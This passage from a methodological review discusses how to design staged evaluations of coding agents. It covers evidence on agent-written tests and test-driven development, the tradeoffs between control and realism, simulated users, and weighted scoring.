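Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of adding tests were 1.5 to 1.6 times as high when a coding agent took part. The odds of changing or deleting existing tests were lower. Maintaining old tests is a separate skill, because the developer has to decide whether a failing test has found a fault or is outdated. A staged evaluation could measure this skill by leaving an outdated test in the workspace and checking whether the agent updates it.

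Relying on the agent's tests instead of guard tests would be more realistic but much less accurate. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests for a fixed set of correct and incorrect repairs. Only 26.8% of the repairs that passed its tests were correct. Training the model to write tests that catch wrong repairs raised this to 41.7%. Both figures depend on how many of the repairs in the set were correct.

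How realistic it is for agents to build on their own code depends on the project. In the most common way of working in SWE-chat, agents write more than 99% of the code. In the projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, only 16% of pull requests showed signs of an agent, so agents there probably work mostly on code written by people. Developers also review changes before accepting them. An evaluation that reports a failed step and allows a repair is therefore closer to a project with reviews than one that carries the failure forward without comment, which resembles a project where nobody noticed the fault.

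### Whether test-first work in small steps is good practice

The evidence for the benefits of test-driven development is mixed for people and weak for agents, so the practice gives only limited support to the claim that small, test-guarded steps are realistic because good programmers work this way.

#### An experiment with students

Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*, had computer science students write a bowling scorekeeping program. The setup closely resembles a staged evaluation. The students received small requests in a fixed order and built on their own code, and some requests changed earlier features. The researchers then graded the programs with 105 hidden tests.

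In an experiment with 35 students, one group wrote each test before the code it checked, and the other wrote its tests after finishing each feature. The analysis included 24 of the students. The test-first group wrote 52% more tests per hour on average, but its programs were no better. It also completed 28% more features per hour, though a difference that size could easily be due to chance in such a small experiment.

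Students who wrote more tests per hour also completed more features per hour, and Erdogmus and colleagues suggest that testing first makes programmers more productive by encouraging them to write more tests. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because both rates are calculated by dividing by hours worked, which can make them rise and fall together even if tests don't help.

Both groups worked in small steps, so the experiment measures only the effect of the order in which they wrote tests and code. Its authors also warn that the artificially small requests may have increased the time spent on testing.

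#### Experiments with agents

*TDD inside the agent loop* describes a small Thoughtworks trial, run by Birgitta Böckeler, in which Claude Opus 4.8 usually ranked programs written without TDD instructions above those written with them. On the largest task, programs written without the instructions ranked both first and last.

One possible reason is that the agents without TDD worked out the whole design before writing any code, instead of letting the first test determine it. One task was a report generator with four stages. In its first batch, both programs written without TDD had a separate module for each stage, while both TDD programs put everything in one module.

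The tiny sample and the reliance on one model's judgement weaken the evidence, as does the fact that no run followed TDD perfectly. Three of the five batches also reused the same two programs written without TDD, and Opus did not always rank those two in the same order.

If this explanation is right, staged evaluations create a similar obstacle by hiding later requests. Hiding them is realistic when users don't yet know what they will want, but artificial when a team would have had the full specification from the start.

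Larger studies from 2026 also give little reason to tell agents to test first:

- Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, gave four models all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 per model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The prompts concerned whether to write tests, not when.
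- Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, ran the 100-task trial, mentioned earlier, in which TDD instructions led the agent to break more existing tests. This increase is less alarming than it looks, because three patches caused 603 of the 799 failures. The number of patches that broke anything was 26 of 86 without the instructions and 25 of 75 with them.
- The survey by Liang and colleagues cites a test of two sets of TDD instructions with Claude Haiku 4.5. One raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks, and the other lowered it from 80% to 70% on ten. Each difference amounts to a single task.

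Testing first may still produce better tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), test suites from a test-driven workflow found 8% to 18% more faults than those from an ordinary agent workflow, depending on the model. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that writing tests first improved the code slightly and that letting the model revise both the tests and the code afterwards helped more.

Small, test-guarded steps are one reasonable way to develop software, but the evidence does not show that they are the best way for people or agents. The case for using them in an evaluation must therefore depend on what evaluators can learn from them about an agent.

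### What control and realism each give up

If an agent fails to add tag search during a real session, the cause may be a vague request, faulty existing code, or an impatient user. Nobody can replay the session with only one of these changed, but a controlled evaluation allows it, as when the author reruns a step from reference code.

Pooling records of natural work across projects can also be misleading. When Milanese and colleagues pooled all their projects, pull requests with and without agents changed test code almost equally often, at 60.1% and 59.4%. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high with an agent. The pooled figures hid this difference because projects vary in both their testing habits and their use of agents. The within-project comparison still doesn't establish that agents caused the difference, because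 developers choose which work to give them.

Simulated users make an evaluation more realistic but harder to repeat. In *SWE-INTERACT*, GPT 5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user, but lower when GPT 5.5 played the user. With 75 tasks, the reversal could be due to chance or to how the simulated users behaved. With GPT 5.5 as the agent, the Opus 4.7 user sent about seven messages per task and the GPT 5.5 user sent about 13. Slinko and colleagues recommend a core set of tasks with fixed messages, identical for every agent, plus a smaller set with users who respond.

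A natural mix of requests also provides little evidence about rare ones. If 3% of a team's requests concern code organisation, an evaluator would need about 1,000 natural requests to get 30 of that kind. A controlled evaluation can simply include 30, but its average score no longer reflects the team's usual mix of requests.

Weighting can correct the mix. Suppose an agent passes 80% of functionality steps, 50% of organisation steps and 40% of architecture steps. With equal numbers of each, it scores 57%. If 80% of the team's requests are for functionality, 15% for organisation and 5% for architecture, the weighted score is

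0.80 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 73.5%

This corrects only for how often each kind of request occurs. The agent may do much worse when the same requests are vague or the user changes direction, and fixed steps with complete instructions can't measure how much worse.

An author can measure some of these effects by adding one realistic feature at a time. For step 4 of the notes program, half of the attempts could start with the complete instruction and the other half with "I need a way to find notes by topic". After the agent's first response, the second group would get a fixed message with the missing details, and the first group would get a neutral message to keep the number of responses equal. With the same starting code and final tests, the difference in pass rates would measure the effect of learning the details late. It would not measure how well the agent asks questions, because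 the details arrive whether or not it asks.
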